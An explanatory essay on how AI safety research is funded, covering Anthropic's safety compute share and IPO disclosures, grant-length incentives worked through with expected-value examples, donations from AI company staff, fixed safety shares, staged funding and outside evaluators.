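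In 2024, a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan assumes a laboratory that gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and 50 percent to building stronger models, so safety gets about 9 percent of the two combined. Anthropic's 6 percent is below both shares, but nobody has shown what the right share is.

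The figure is also weak evidence of Anthropic's horizon. Soni describes it as safety work in general, but Ghaffary describes it as safety monitoring. Monitoring today's AI agents protects the company this month, while research on future systems may take years to produce benefits. A company could double its safety share by adding monitors and still neglect research on future systems.

Staff counts are no better as a measure of safety effort, because they capture less of it as AI systems take over more research. Mint's opinion column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to* puts the number of people who work on safety at AI companies at a few hundred, compared with the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic alone employs.

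### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic published its share-offering prospectus on 26 October 2026. In a draft that Reuters reviewed, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, but gave no figure for safety. As in Stein's model, investors who can't see the amount can't tell whether low earnings reflect careful research or poor management.

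Anthropic warns that safety failures could force it to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). It also says its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Its prospectus has 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

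The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing are weak evidence that the company will spend more on safety. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These warnings also protect companies if shareholders later sue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

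Anthropic's voting rules offer some protection against impatient shareholders. Its founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors can't outvote them or take over the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes this as a weakness, because the public must trust the founders to do the right thing and the company gives no assurance that it will achieve its stated purpose. The founders can fund research that takes ten years to produce results, but the voting rules don't require them to.

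Founders who control their company still need money and still face competition. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, but more than $500 billion in spending commitments, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. It will need fast-growing revenue or new investors to meet those commitments, so it still has reason to care about its share price. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if its AI doesn't learn to build better AI.

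### How grant length affects the choice of project

Short grants can produce a similar bias in charitable funding, even though charitable funders have no shareholders. A small sample of published calls for proposals, including the Schmidt Sciences programme's, suggests that grants commonly last one or two years. A funder deciding on renewal before a grant ends has less than the full period's work to judge. If a team needs three months to hire staff and the funder needs three months to decide, a one-year grant leaves six months of work to judge, and a two-year grant leaves eighteen.

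Suppose a researcher can either do one quick project each year, each with a 90 percent chance of a result worth 1, or spend three years on a slow project with a 40 percent chance of a result worth 10. With three years of guaranteed funding, the slow project has an expected value of 4, and the three quick projects have a combined expected value of 2.7. If the grant instead comes up for renewal every year, and the funder always renews after a result but only half the time without one, the slow project has to be renewed twice before it can produce a result. Its expected value falls to 1, while that of the quick projects stays above 2.5. Even with a two-year grant and a single renewal, the slow project's expected value is only 2.

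The researcher will sensibly choose quick work. The funder will then see a series of successful grants and few ambitious proposals, and may wrongly conclude that researchers have no ambitious ideas.

Short projects can still be the right choice when AI changes quickly. In the example, suppose new models have a 30 percent chance each year of making a research question irrelevant. The slow project then has a 34 percent chance of still mattering when it ends, and its expected value with guaranteed funding drops from 4 to 1.4. The quick projects are worth 1.9, because the researcher can choose a new question each year. The slow project is better only if the yearly chance of irrelevance is below about 18 percent.

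The appearance of new models is an argument for short projects more than for short grants. A funder can guarantee a researcher's salary for three years and let the researcher change direction when a new model appears. Short grants make more sense when the funder doubts the team, or when most of the cost is equipment or computing power for one experiment.

### Money from AI company staff

Share offerings could soon give AI safety a new group of donors. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees who care about safety to become very rich within a year or so, and worries that they will have too few organisations to fund. He writes about political donations, where a handful of advocacy groups use similar tactics. Donors could give more than these groups can use well, or give nothing. Leicht wants to build a wider range of organisations before the money arrives.

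Research funding could grow faster than the supply of good supervisors, who take time to train. But a large one-off gift lets an institute plan further ahead than a yearly budget does. A donor who sells $50 million of shares can guarantee an institute $5 million a year for ten years, so the institute can hire people for work that would earn no credit in an annual review.

A donor who keeps shares in AI companies and gives a little each year makes safety research funding depend on how well those companies do. A serious AI incident could lower share prices and donations just as demand for safety work rises. Staff may also hesitate to fund research that could hurt their employer. Anthropic's share structure encourages pledges by giving employees extra votes on some matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have promised to charity. However, a pledge doesn't determine when the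 money will arrive or what it will support.

### Fixed shares, staged funding and outside evaluators

Reserving a fixed share of resources for safety, such as 20 percent of research computing power, protects the work from a manager who needs to raise this quarter's earnings. If the share applies to every developer, it also reduces the disadvantage of spending on safety when rivals don't. Nobody knows how productive safety research will be, but in Gan's model a regulator that sets a fixed share without knowing this does almost as well as one that knows, except when safety work also makes models more capable.

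A rule that requires companies to use a fixed share of their research computing power for safety is easy to evade if work that also helps capability can count. Suppose a company uses 6 percent of that computing power for safety alone, 14 percent for work that helps both safety and capability, and 80 percent for capability alone. It can meet a 20 percent target by relabeling the mixed work as safety. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but they can't easily tell what the research is for. A fixed share therefore needs a rule for counting mixed work, and someone with enough access to apply it.

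Staged funding suits projects whose early results help show whether they are likely to succeed. The funder sets aside money for the whole project but releases it in stages, with the dates and conditions set at the start. Suppose a project costs $1 million a year for five years, and there is a 60 percent chance that a review after year two will show it has failed. Paying for all five years costs $5 million. If the funder stops paying for projects that fail the review, the average cost is $3.2 million, so the same budget can start about 56 percent more projects.

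A grant can set out in advance what a team must show and guarantee three more years of funding if it succeeds, unlike an ordinary two-year grant. A new model may change the problem before the scheduled review, so the agreement could allow an extra review when that happens. The drawback is that the funder can't spend the reserved money on other projects until the review.

Developers could use the same method for their own safety programmes, with money they can't move to other uses between reviews. But a company that sets the conditions and judges whether it has met them can find a reason to pass itself. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, for example, is the company's yearly assessment of itself, with closing comments from a trust it set up to help govern it.

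Outside evaluators can provide a stricter check. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

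Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of computing power that goes to safety. If they publish their findings, investors could see safety spending that they currently cannot, which would weaken the pressure Stein describes.

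Evaluators would do less to reduce competitive pressure. They can report that a company needs more time to make a model safe, but the company still loses customers if it waits and its rivals don't. Their reports could help enforce a joint slowdown, since each company would want proof that the others were complying. To provide that proof, evaluators would need access that a company can't withdraw after a bad report, and income that doesn't depend on the companies they assess.
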